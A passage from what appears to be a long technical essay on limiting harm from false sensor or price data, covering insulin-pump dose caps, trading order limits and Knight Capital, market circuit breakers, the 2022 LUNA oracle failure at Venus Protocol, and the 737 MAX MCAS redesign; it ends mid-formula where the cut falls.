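People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and tells a pump to deliver it. These systems usually rely on one sensor. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) reported that developers hadn't agreed on whether safety required a second sensor.

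A falsely high glucose reading can make the system give too much insulin and lower the patient's glucose dangerously. According to Blauw and colleagues, the effect of rapid-acting insulin peaks after roughly 90 minutes and may last up to eight hours. When the patient starts to feel unwell, some of the overdose may not yet have taken effect. Blauw and colleagues therefore recommend capping the amount of insulin the pump can give in a set period.

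OpenAPS, an open-source design that lets patients build an automated insulin delivery system from existing pumps and sensors, combines several limits on dosing. A pump can deliver insulin as a single dose, called a bolus, or at a continuous background rate, called the basal rate. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they give one, so a program that kept repeating a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount. The original OpenAPS algorithm therefore can't give boluses and can only set a temporary basal rate. Repeating that command extends the temporary rate slightly without changing it. If the program crashes or loses contact with the pump, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to the patient's normal schedule.

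OpenAPS also caps the temporary rate at the lowest of three values: the maximum set on the pump, three times the highest basal rate in the patient's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for the current time. If these are 4, 3 and 3.2 units an hour, the cap is 3. The cap is meant to ensure that the patient can always make up for excess insulin by eating fast-acting carbohydrates.

The rate cap slows an overdose but does not prevent it. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 250 when the true value is already at the target of 100. A simple calculation gives a correction of three extra units, enough to lower glucose by 150. If the scheduled rate is 0.8 units an hour and the cap is 3, the pump can add 2.2 extra units an hour and will deliver all three in about 80 minutes.

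OpenAPS also limits how much extra insulin can be active in the body. Its designers added this limit because most pumps' dose calculators ignore changes to the basal rate, so a patient who followed the calculator could take too large a bolus. The limit also reduces the overdose that a false reading can cause. With a limit of one unit, the pump in the example would stop adding insulin after about 27 minutes. One extra unit is still enough to lower the patient's glucose from 100 to about 50, which is too low, so the setting has to suit the patient. The default is zero, so a high reading alone never makes OpenAPS add insulin beyond the patient's usual background supply.

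OpenAPS's limit on active insulin still works when the glucose reading is false, because OpenAPS calculates active insulin from the pump's record of past doses rather than from the glucose sensor. But as old insulin wears off, the calculated amount falls and the agent may give more. If the limit is set above zero and the sensor reads too high all night, the patient can receive extra insulin all night.

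A later version of OpenAPS gives small boluses after meals. It first sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back to a safe level if the patient absorbs no more food. For example, if the normal rate is one unit an hour, giving one unit now and nothing for the next hour leaves the total after an hour unchanged. The system can't remove insulin it has given, but it can compensate by withholding insulin it would have given later.

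### Caps in commercial systems

*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Adolfsson, Hanas and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits that commercial systems place on insulin doses. The Control-IQ system gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, equal to 60% of the calculated need. The Omnipod 5 can raise its basal rate to four times an adaptive rate that it calculates for the patient. The MiniMed 780G can give correction doses every five minutes, up to 8% of the patient's total daily insulin in 45 minutes.

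A cap on each short period can still allow a large total over a long one. There are 32 periods of 45 minutes in a day, so the MiniMed's cap would by itself allow corrections of 32 × 8%, or 256% of the daily total. The system has other protections, including a check that a correction is unlikely to make glucose too low within two hours, but that prediction relies on the same sensor.

The MiniMed and the Omnipod also calculate their caps from the insulin the patient has recently received. If a sensor reads too high for several days, the doses rise, and the caps may rise with them. Fixed limits avoid this problem. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, a guide to a related program for Android phones, lists maximum basal rates that depend only on the type of patient, such as 2 units an hour for a child and 10 for an adult. The user can choose a lower maximum but not a higher one.

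The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the dosing programs and the sensors. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires a dosing program to operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds and to maintain safe treatment when it loses contact with the sensor or pump. The program must use approved types of sensor and pump and keep a record of its commands. The rule sets no maximum dose, so manufacturers choose their own caps and must show that they control the risks.

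The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study of the sensor to show, with 95% confidence, that more than 99% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL are within 40% of the laboratory value. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so one that only just met this standard could be wrong by more than 40% nearly three times a day. The study must also contain no case in which the sensor reads above 180 when the true value is below 70, or below 70 when the true value is above 180. The study covers only the sensors tested, so a later manufacturing fault can still produce inaccurate ones.

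### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. The cause was a fault on one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* put the recall in the most serious category and reported that the number of serious injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026.

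Someone who trusts a falsely low reading may skip or delay insulin, or eat carbohydrates they don't need. The notices give no separate figures for automated pumps, but a dosing program would respond similarly. OpenAPS, for example, stops insulin when the reading is below a threshold and not rising. The caps on insulin would not prevent this, because a dose of zero is within all of them.

Too little insulin raises blood glucose and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A minimum dose would protect a patient whose glucose reading was falsely low, but if the reading were correct, the dose could push glucose even lower. OpenAPS is designed to risk giving too little insulin because withholding it for a short time usually does less harm than an overdose.

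A designer could limit how long an insulin pump may stay off before the patient has to check the glucose sensor. Abbott tells users to rely on a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms. The meter tests a drop of blood, so a fault in the sensor doesn't affect its reading.

Some experimental systems can also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Blauw and colleagues note that insulin can only lower glucose, and that glucagon could help correct an insulin overdose. But glucagon works less well when there is a lot of insulin in the body, and a falsely high reading that causes an overdose can also delay the glucagon.

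### Order limits in trading

Trading programs also act on data feeds, and a false price can make them buy or sell within milliseconds. Before 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checking them first, a practice known as naked access. The SEC decided that brokers had to check orders before they reached the market, because later checks could not keep mistaken orders out. It gave an example involving $720 million worth of such orders.

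The resulting rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers both single orders and totals, and lets each broker set its own limits. A broker's controls must reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. They must also reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset limit on credit or capital.

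*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends limits on the size of each order and on the total position a trader can build up in a day. A trading system should refuse orders for any product that has no size limit, so that forgetting to set one doesn't let the agent place orders of any size.

A position limit should also count orders that the market hasn't filled yet. Suppose a trader may hold at most 1,000 shares, already has 600, and has an unfilled order to buy 300 more. If the system counts only the shares already held, it will accept a new order to buy 200, since 600 + 200 is 800. But if both orders go through, the trader will hold 1,100.

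FIA also recommends limiting how many times a program can complete a trade and re-enter the market without human involvement. A program that reaches the limit is turned off until an authorised person turns it back on. Because only a person can reset the count, the limit caps the number of trades even if nobody notices a problem.

Trading programs should check their data as well. If a price is too old or too far from recent ones, FIA advises blocking the orders that depend on it while someone investigates. An attacker may get past such a check with a plausible false price, but the limits on orders and positions still apply.

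### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers, lost more than $460 million because of a program with no effective limit on its total orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that activated the new software on the seven servers activated the old code on the eighth.

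The program was supposed to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them until the customer had all the shares. The old code had once counted the shares bought and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved this counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code. The server therefore kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the server never received this information.

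In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so an ordinary cap on order size would not have stopped them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The unwanted shares went into a Knight account with a position limit of $2 million, and the final positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The limit had no effect because it wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Knight relied on employees to watch a screen that showed positions but not their limits. The screen raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

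While trying to find the fault, Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those too. An automatic limit on the total would have stopped the orders before anyone had to work out the cause. Comparing the orders leaving the program with the customers' orders coming in could also have caught the problem.

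Nobody had falsified any data that day, but Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through false data ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using the test prices to generate quotes when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for not asking whether its controls could stop erroneous orders, whatever their cause.

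The SEC's rule was already in force, and Knight's own review had concluded that the company complied with it. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Measuring the effect

A cap works as intended only if its units measure the harm the agent can do. Insulin pumps measure doses by volume, but *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that some people use insulin at twice the usual concentration. With that insulin, a pump capped at 2 units an hour could deliver the effect of 4. Similarly, a limit of 300 shares per order allows a $6,000 order at $20 a share but a $600,000 order at $2,000 a share.

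A dollar limit can also fail if the dollar value comes from the feed that the attacker has falsified. Suppose an agent may sell at most $10,000 of a token each day. If the token is worth $100 but the feed reports $1, the agent can sell 10,000 tokens, worth $1 million, without exceeding its limit. A cap on the number of tokens would avoid this, as would valuing the tokens at a price from an independent source.

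Limiting the size of an action does not help when the action can do all its harm at once, as opening a valve or sending someone a password can. Limiting the number of such actions helps only if the limit is zero. Developers who train AI systems on a grader's scores have a related problem because they can limit how much training changes a system without knowing how much harm a given change will do.

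### Enforcing the cap outside the agent

If an attacker takes over the agent's software, any limit inside it may stop working. The SEC's rule puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. FIA recommends that traders, brokers and exchanges each set their own order limits, and that people outside the trading team manage the position limits where possible.

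An insulin pump can limit the rate at which a faulty dosing program delivers insulin. The pumps that OpenAPS uses ignore any command for a basal rate above the pump's own maximum. OpenAPS itself applies the tighter caps of three and four times the scheduled rates, so if it failed completely, only the pump's maximum would remain. The patient should set that maximum with such a failure in mind.

Blauw and colleagues recommend a separate safety layer that examines every request for insulin and reduces or blocks the unsafe ones. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a layer, which limits active insulin, and proposes a method for adjusting the limit during the day. Adjusting the limit can make treatment more effective, but it also gives attackers a reason to target anything that can raise it. Similarly, a spending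 cap for an AI assistant that buys things is safer if the bank enforces it than if it is in the assistant's instructions.

### Many agents on one feed

A cap on each agent doesn't limit the total harm when many agents use the same source. If 10,000 agents follow one price feed and each may lose at most $10,000 a day, a single false price can cost them $100 million without any agent exceeding its cap. An attacker's possible gain grows with the number of agents, while the cost of falsifying the feed stays the same.

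The agents can also affect one another. If a false price makes thousands of them sell, the real price falls, and other agents may then sell in response to the lower price, which is now correct. The SEC warned that an error in one security could spread through connected markets in this way. As an example of how fast markets can move, it cited 6 May 2010, when US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered soon afterward.

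A limit placed at a point that all the actions pass through can restrict their combined size or rate. A broker can cap the combined orders of its customers, and an exchange can limit orders from everyone. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but no automatic limit for the whole firm. Insulin pumps have no such shared point, so a faulty production line can lead to wrong readings for many patients at once, even if every pump stays within its limits.

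OpenAPS limits each small bolus to a third of the insulin needed, because a patient may have two controllers running and both might respond to the same high reading before either detects the other's dose. Two simultaneous doses then add up to two-thirds of the insulin needed. Three controllers would deliver the full amount and four would exceed it, so the limit works only because the designers assumed a particular number of agents.

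### When the agent needs to do more

A cap that prevents a harmful action can also prevent a necessary one. Illness, puberty and high-fat meals can raise a patient's need for insulin well above normal. According to *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*, automated systems may then struggle, often because their safety limits stop them from giving enough. Patients have to give themselves extra doses, which is more work and risks an overdose.

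An attacker who feeds an agent false readings in the morning can make it use up its daily limit on actions, leaving it unable to respond to a real emergency in the afternoon. A separate reserve for emergencies would help, provided that readings from the same source can't release it.

Limits can sometimes be tighter on actions that add risk than on those that reduce it. FIA says that a limit on how many messages a trader can send should never block a request to cancel an order. This works because cancelling an order can't add unwanted trades, although it can remove an order meant to offset a risk. With insulin, whether a larger dose adds or reduces risk depends on the patient's true glucose level, which is the quantity in doubt.

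Some systems let the user raise the limit temporarily. CamAPS FX, another commercial insulin system, has a "Boost" setting that increases delivery by about 35%, according to Adolfsson and colleagues. But a patient who turns it on because of a falsely high reading will make the overdose worse, so the decision to exceed a limit should be based on a second source, such as a blood test.

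## Circuit breakers and what happens after a stop

An action limit slows the damage from a false reading, but the agent keeps acting on that reading until somebody intervenes. A circuit breaker suspends activity automatically. Its designer has to decide what trips it, what it suspends, what state it leaves the system in, and who or what restarts it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from stock exchanges, because they have used circuit breakers since 1988.

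### How the US stock market stops

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a share-price index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges responded by designing a circuit breaker for the whole market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current version, which compares the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies, with its previous close every second. If the index has fallen 7%, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m. To restart trading, each share's main exchange holds an auction, which collects the waiting orders and tries to match buyers with sellers at a single price.

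Under a separate rule, each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The market-wide breaker is itself an agent that acts on a single source, the index calculated by S&P Dow Jones Indices. The company calculates the index at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London and compares the results. The Working Group still called the calculation a "single point of failure" because no other organisation was calculating the index independently. The company said it would arrange for one to do so.

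The group preferred an index to the price of any one product because a single product's price is easier to disturb. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders moved a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar sudden drop could trip a circuit breaker based only on the fund's price.

A stop also has to reach every market it is meant to cover. When the breaker tripped in March 2020, automatic messages halted more than 9,000 shares. But CME, the Chicago exchange where futures on the index trade, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

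### Choosing the trigger

US exchanges have set the trigger too low at some times and too high at others. In 1988 they chose a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then about 12%. Because they had fixed the number of points, the trigger became easier to reach as share prices rose. They raised it to 350 points in January 1997, but by October that was only 4.5%. The breaker tripped for the first time at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997. Trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow fell another 200 points, and a second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the first trigger had been too low, since the Dow had fallen by that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945 and there was little sign that buyers had disappeared.

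The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, so the breaker never tripped. The exchanges lowered the trigger to 7% in the next revision and have kept it there since. The S&P 500 fell that far during a trading day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021, so needless halts should be rare.

A trigger can also depend on how fast prices fall. During the flash crash, CME's system detected a rapid 5% fall in S&P 500 futures and paused trading in them for five seconds. The fall ended at about the same time, although this doesn't prove that the pause ended it. Such a short pause does little harm if it is unnecessary, so the exchange can use a more sensitive trigger.

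South Korea's circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes after the main index, the KOSPI, has stayed at least 8% down for more than a minute (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The one-minute wait filters out brief errors, but it also gives trading programs another minute to act on false prices.

Korea also has a more sensitive breaker, the sidecar, which suspends program trading for five minutes but lets people keep placing their own orders. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that it had tripped 43 times on the KOSPI by late July, about once every three trading days, compared with 26 times in 2008. Share prices often kept falling until the full breaker tripped too, which had happened eight times by 29 July, according to *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The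 Korea Times, 2026). In September, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) described growing doubts about whether the sidecar still worked.

Prices may have been responding to real news, so the pauses didn't necessarily fail. On 15 October, Korea's smaller KOSDAQ market fell more than 7%, tripping both the sidecar and the full breaker. By the next afternoon the market had regained more than 5%. The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reports that the sidecar tripped again because prices were rising too fast.

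### The halts of March 2020

The US breaker tripped four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 9, 12 and 16 March it tripped within six minutes of the 9:30 a.m. opening. On the 16th it tripped after one second, before most of the shares in the index had started trading. On 18 March it tripped at 12:56 p.m. The index fell further after each halt, to lows between 8.0% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% trigger.

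The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its main evidence was that price quotes became steadier after trading resumed. But the first minutes of the day are often the most volatile, as the group says, so quotes would probably have settled somewhat on the mornings of the first three halts even if trading had continued. The group's members were also judging their own rule, since they were exchanges and the industry's own regulator, advised by trading firms.

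*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared how an affected group and an unaffected one changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The trading halts made prices more volatile just after markets reopened and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most.

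Critics say that most of the halts were unnecessary. One critic, Angel, argues in IFLR's *PRIMER* that it makes no sense to stop a market that has just been closed all night. The Working Group replied that news could break at 9:29 and that technical problems tend to appear around the opening.

### China's breaker and the rush to sell

China introduced a breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. The breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. On 4 January, its first day, the index fell 5% at 1:12 p.m. and reached 7% six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index fell 5% at 9:42 a.m. and reached 7% one minute after trading resumed, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*. The regulator suspended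 the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker had not been the main cause of the fall, but "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

Investors who expected the market to close for the day had a reason to sell while they could. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how it could arise. Anyone who still holds shares when trading stops can't sell them if the news gets worse, so some investors sell early. Their sales lower the price and bring the threshold closer, which gives other investors more reason to sell.

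Chen and colleagues then looked for the effect in trades of S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, as the market approached a threshold, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose faster and faster. The bad news itself may have caused some of this, since the market gets close to a threshold only on days when it has fallen a long way.

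Other studies contradict this. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short pauses on two large European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, and falling prices tended to reverse, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the trigger level. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, similarly found that traders held back just before the US halts of March 2020.

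The length of the stop may explain part of the disagreement. An investor has little reason to panic about a pause of a few minutes, but being unable to sell until the next day is a serious risk. In China the threshold that closed the market was only two percentage points below the one that paused it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the two days of halts there delayed the market's adjustment to a new price and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that a breaker seemed to strengthen the pull of another limit, the maximum price allowed for a share. For the few shares studied, which reached that maximum during a market collapse, the pull was by one measure six times as strong when the market index was 3% away from tripping the breaker.

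The Working Group saw no sign of a magnet effect at 7%, because the index kept falling after the halts instead of settling near the trigger. This is weak evidence, since a magnet effect would appear before a halt. The index fell at least 6% on five days in the group's recent data and reached 7% on four of them, but five days are too few to draw a conclusion from.

Chen told Vereckey that a threshold should be wider in a market that normally moves more. A 5% fall is five standard deviations if daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%, but only two if it is 2.5%. Chen also doubts that price alone is a good trigger and would look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. According to *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect in theory.

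### Two false headlines

Because the price falls in these cases mostly reflected real events, a false headline is a cleaner test of whether a breaker protects agents from a corrupted source. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Silverstein (2013), in *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*, reports that the Dow fell from 14,697 to 14,549, or about 1%, between 1:08 and 1:10, and had recovered by 1:13. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. The agency denied the report at 1:12, according to The Washington Times (2013).

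The market-wide breaker did not trip, because its first trigger was seven times as large as the fall. A 1% trigger would have tripped on many ordinary days. Even if such a breaker had stopped trading at 1:10 for 15 minutes, it would have helped only those who were about to sell at the false price. The people who had already sold would still have lost money, and everyone else would have waited until 1:25 for a recovery that took three minutes.

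Checking a second source would have worked better than a circuit breaker. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false tweet never appeared on AP's own newswire. A trading program that waited for the wire to confirm the news would not have sold.

On 7 April 2025, after President Trump's new tariffs had pushed share prices down, a false report spread that he was considering pausing them for 90 days for every country except China. Euronews (2025) traced it to an account on X with about 800 followers, which posted it about two hours after an interview with Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser. The claim may have been a misunderstanding of what Hassett said. According to Michigan Public (2025), an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated it about a minute after the first post, the television channel CNBC mentioned it on air, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC.

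Between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., the S&P 500 rose nearly 6%, adding $2.4 trillion in value, according to The Journal. It lost almost all of that gain after the White House denied the report (Fortune, 2025). Requiring a second source would not have protected an agent that counted CNBC and Reuters as separate sources, because both were repeating the same post.

The market-wide breaker could not have stopped the rise, because it responds only to falls. The bands on single shares cover rises too, but they move with the price. A share that rises steadily by 6% in ten minutes is never more than about 1.5% above its average over the previous five minutes, so it stays inside a 5% band. A band that follows recent prices can therefore miss a gradual error, as a rate-of-change check can.

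A halt protects people from a false report only if the report is corrected before trading resumes. The Associated Press denied its false report within five minutes, but CNBC took about 20 minutes to correct its own, according to PolitiFact. In the 2025 case, a five-minute pause starting at 10:10 would probably have ended while the false report was still moving prices.

### When stopping makes things worse

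During the flash crash of 2010, several high-speed trading firms suspected that their data feeds were wrong and stopped trading. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) explains that this was prudent for each firm, because a fast trader with thin profit margins can quickly lose a lot of money on bad data. But these firms normally buy when others want to sell. With many of them gone, prices became highly erratic. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds, according to IT Brew. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

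Each firm could safely stop trading, since it then couldn't buy at a bad price, but the market as a whole was safe only if enough firms kept trading. A designer who gives many agents the same breaker should consider what happens if they all stop at once.

### The LUNA price floor

In May 2022, a safeguard stopped a price feed while the programs that relied on it kept running. The feed was Chainlink's for LUNA, the Terra blockchain's token, which was collapsing after being worth almost $120 just over a month earlier. The feed had a built-in minimum price, which Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* puts at $0.10. CodeHawks' *ChainlinkAdapterOracle will return the wrong price for asset* (2023) describes such limits as a circuit breaker that rejects prices outside a set range. A minimum catches errors, but if the true price falls below it, the feed keeps supplying a price that is too high.

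The LUNA price feed stopped at $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, according to Venus Protocol, a program that lends cryptocurrency against collateral. Venus kept accepting LUNA as collateral at that price. Its team noticed four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01. By then, someone could buy 10,000 LUNA for $100, deposit them as collateral that Venus valued at $1,070, and borrow several hundred dollars' worth of other tokens. The borrower could then keep those tokens and abandon the LUNA.

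According to Venus's first statement, quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA, valued at more than $24 million, and borrowed about $13.5 million. At $0.01 each, the tokens were worth only $2.3 million. Venus paused all its lending at about 15:15, nearly six hours after the feed had stopped and about two hours after its team had noticed. It initially put the shortfall at about $14.2 million. A smaller lender, Blizz Finance, lost everything it held, about $8.3 million, and closed, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*.

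The price floor made LUNA's reported price wrong without anyone falsifying it. When the feed stopped, it left a plausible number that a lender could mistake for the current price. If the feed had returned an error instead, each lender would have had to decide what to do without a price. Lenders could also have protected themselves by checking the price's age, but not by checking whether it exactly equaled the minimum, because the last published price was slightly higher.

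Venus said it would in future raise an alarm when a feed stopped updating or differed too much from the market, and then switch to a second feed. If there was none, it would pause only the market for that token. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, describes a later version of Venus that takes prices from several oracles and checks whether they can be trusted.

### Stopping without a safe state

Pausing Venus ended the theft, but it also stopped the lender from selling collateral as prices fell. Suppose a borrower owes $70 against collateral worth $100. Normally the lender would sell the collateral before its value fell below $70. If the collateral falls to $60 during a pause, the lender loses $10, and a longer pause gives the price more time to fall further.

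Venus therefore planned to reopen in a reduced mode. According to ForkLog, users would be able to deposit and repay, but not take out new loans or liquidate positions, because the price oracles would be off. Deposits and repayments don't require price data. Borrowers could reduce their debts and nobody could borrow against overvalued collateral, although Venus remained exposed to further price falls.

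When a temporary rate set by OpenAPS expires, the pump also returns to a fallback that doesn't depend on the glucose sensor, the patient's usual insulin schedule. Such a fallback has to be tolerable for as long as the stop might last.

For an aircraft in flight, the fallback is usually the crew. When a breaker turns off an automatic function, they have to take over at once and work out which instruments to trust. The crew of the flight from Bilbao took almost an hour to work that out. Boeing's revised 737 MAX software turns off a single function and leaves the pilots flying, as the next section explains.

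### Tripping the breaker on purpose

Anyone who would benefit from a stop has a reason to falsify the data that trips the breaker. Suppose a borrower needs an hour to find the money to repay a loan, and being liquidated before then would cost $50,000 in fees. If the lender suspends liquidations whenever two prices disagree, and the borrower can move one of them for $10,000, tripping the breaker is worth the cost.

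Chainlink warns lenders about a design that lets an attacker trip the circuit breaker without touching the main price feed. Some lenders compare their main price with the latest price on a decentralised exchange, a blockchain program for trading tokens. A single large trade can briefly distort the exchange price and trip the breaker. The second source protects the lender from acting on a false price, but it also gives an attacker an easier way to stop the lender from acting at all.

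An attacker can also trip a breaker repeatedly until its operators raise the threshold or switch it off, and then carry out the real attack. China's regulator withdrew its breaker after only two days of halts, even though there had been no attack.

The best protection against someone deliberately tripping a circuit breaker is a trigger that is expensive to move. To trip the US market-wide breaker through trading, someone would have to push down the combined value of 500 large companies by 7%. Narrow scope also helps, because pausing one stock or one token affects fewer people, which gives an attacker less to gain. But if the scope is too narrow, the harm can continue elsewhere, as it did when Chainlink's LUNA feed stopped but the lenders using it kept operating.

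A timed restart limits how long an attacker can keep the system stopped. US rules also allow each 15-minute halt only once a day, which prevents an attacker from triggering it repeatedly. However, once the 7% halt has been used, the market has no protection at that level for the rest of the day. A timer alone is a poor way to restart an agent whose source may still be wrong. If Venus had resumed automatically after a 15-minute pause, it would have gone back to lending against LUNA at $0.107. A lender in that position should wait until an independent source confirms the price. Venus required a vote of its token holders and then a 48-hour delay before restarting, which made a hasty restart unlikely but also prolonged the stop.

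Reduced modes can remove the incentive to trip a breaker. Chainlink suggests that a lender could refuse new loans when a price looks suspicious. The borrower in the example would then gain nothing from tripping the breaker, because the lender could still liquidate the collateral. But the same rule would harm honest borrowers if the suspicious price were falsely low, because the lender would keep selling their collateral.

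## Safeguards in combination: the 737 MAX and the Aave price cap

Designers usually combine several safeguards, so that each covers cases the others miss. Boeing did this when it redesigned the 737 MAX's flight software after two crashes. But safeguards can interfere with each other. In March 2026, a limit meant to protect the price cap at Aave, a blockchain lending program, made the cap trigger $26 million of wrongful liquidations.

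### One sensor and a repeating command

Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In its review of the aircraft's redesign, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that in both crashes a flight-control program called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of false data from one angle-of-attack sensor.

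The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. When a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up and the angle passes a threshold, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then has to pull harder on the column.

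One MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. In the original software, each movement started from wherever the stabiliser already was. Pilots could override the movement with electric trim switches, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, which issued another command five seconds later if the sensor reading was still too high.

Suppose each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots trim back 1.5 degrees each time. Each cycle leaves the stabiliser one degree further out of position, so the fourth command takes it to 5.5 degrees. Every command stays within the limit, which does not apply to the total. The FAA found that repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that the crew could not counter it with the control column alone.

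The crew was the remaining safeguard. The sensor had also malfunctioned on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but the pilots switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the problem, and after the first crash it ordered airlines to adopt a revised emergency procedure. The second crash came four months later, and the FAA then required a design whose safety did not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

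The 737 MAX had a second angle-of-attack sensor. Its display software could warn the pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had meant the warning to be standard.

### Using both sensors

The new software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The software can't identify the faulty sensor, but it doesn't need to, because flight tests confirmed that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS.

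When the sensors differ by less than that, the software calculates

angle used = middle of (left reading, right reading, previous angle used)

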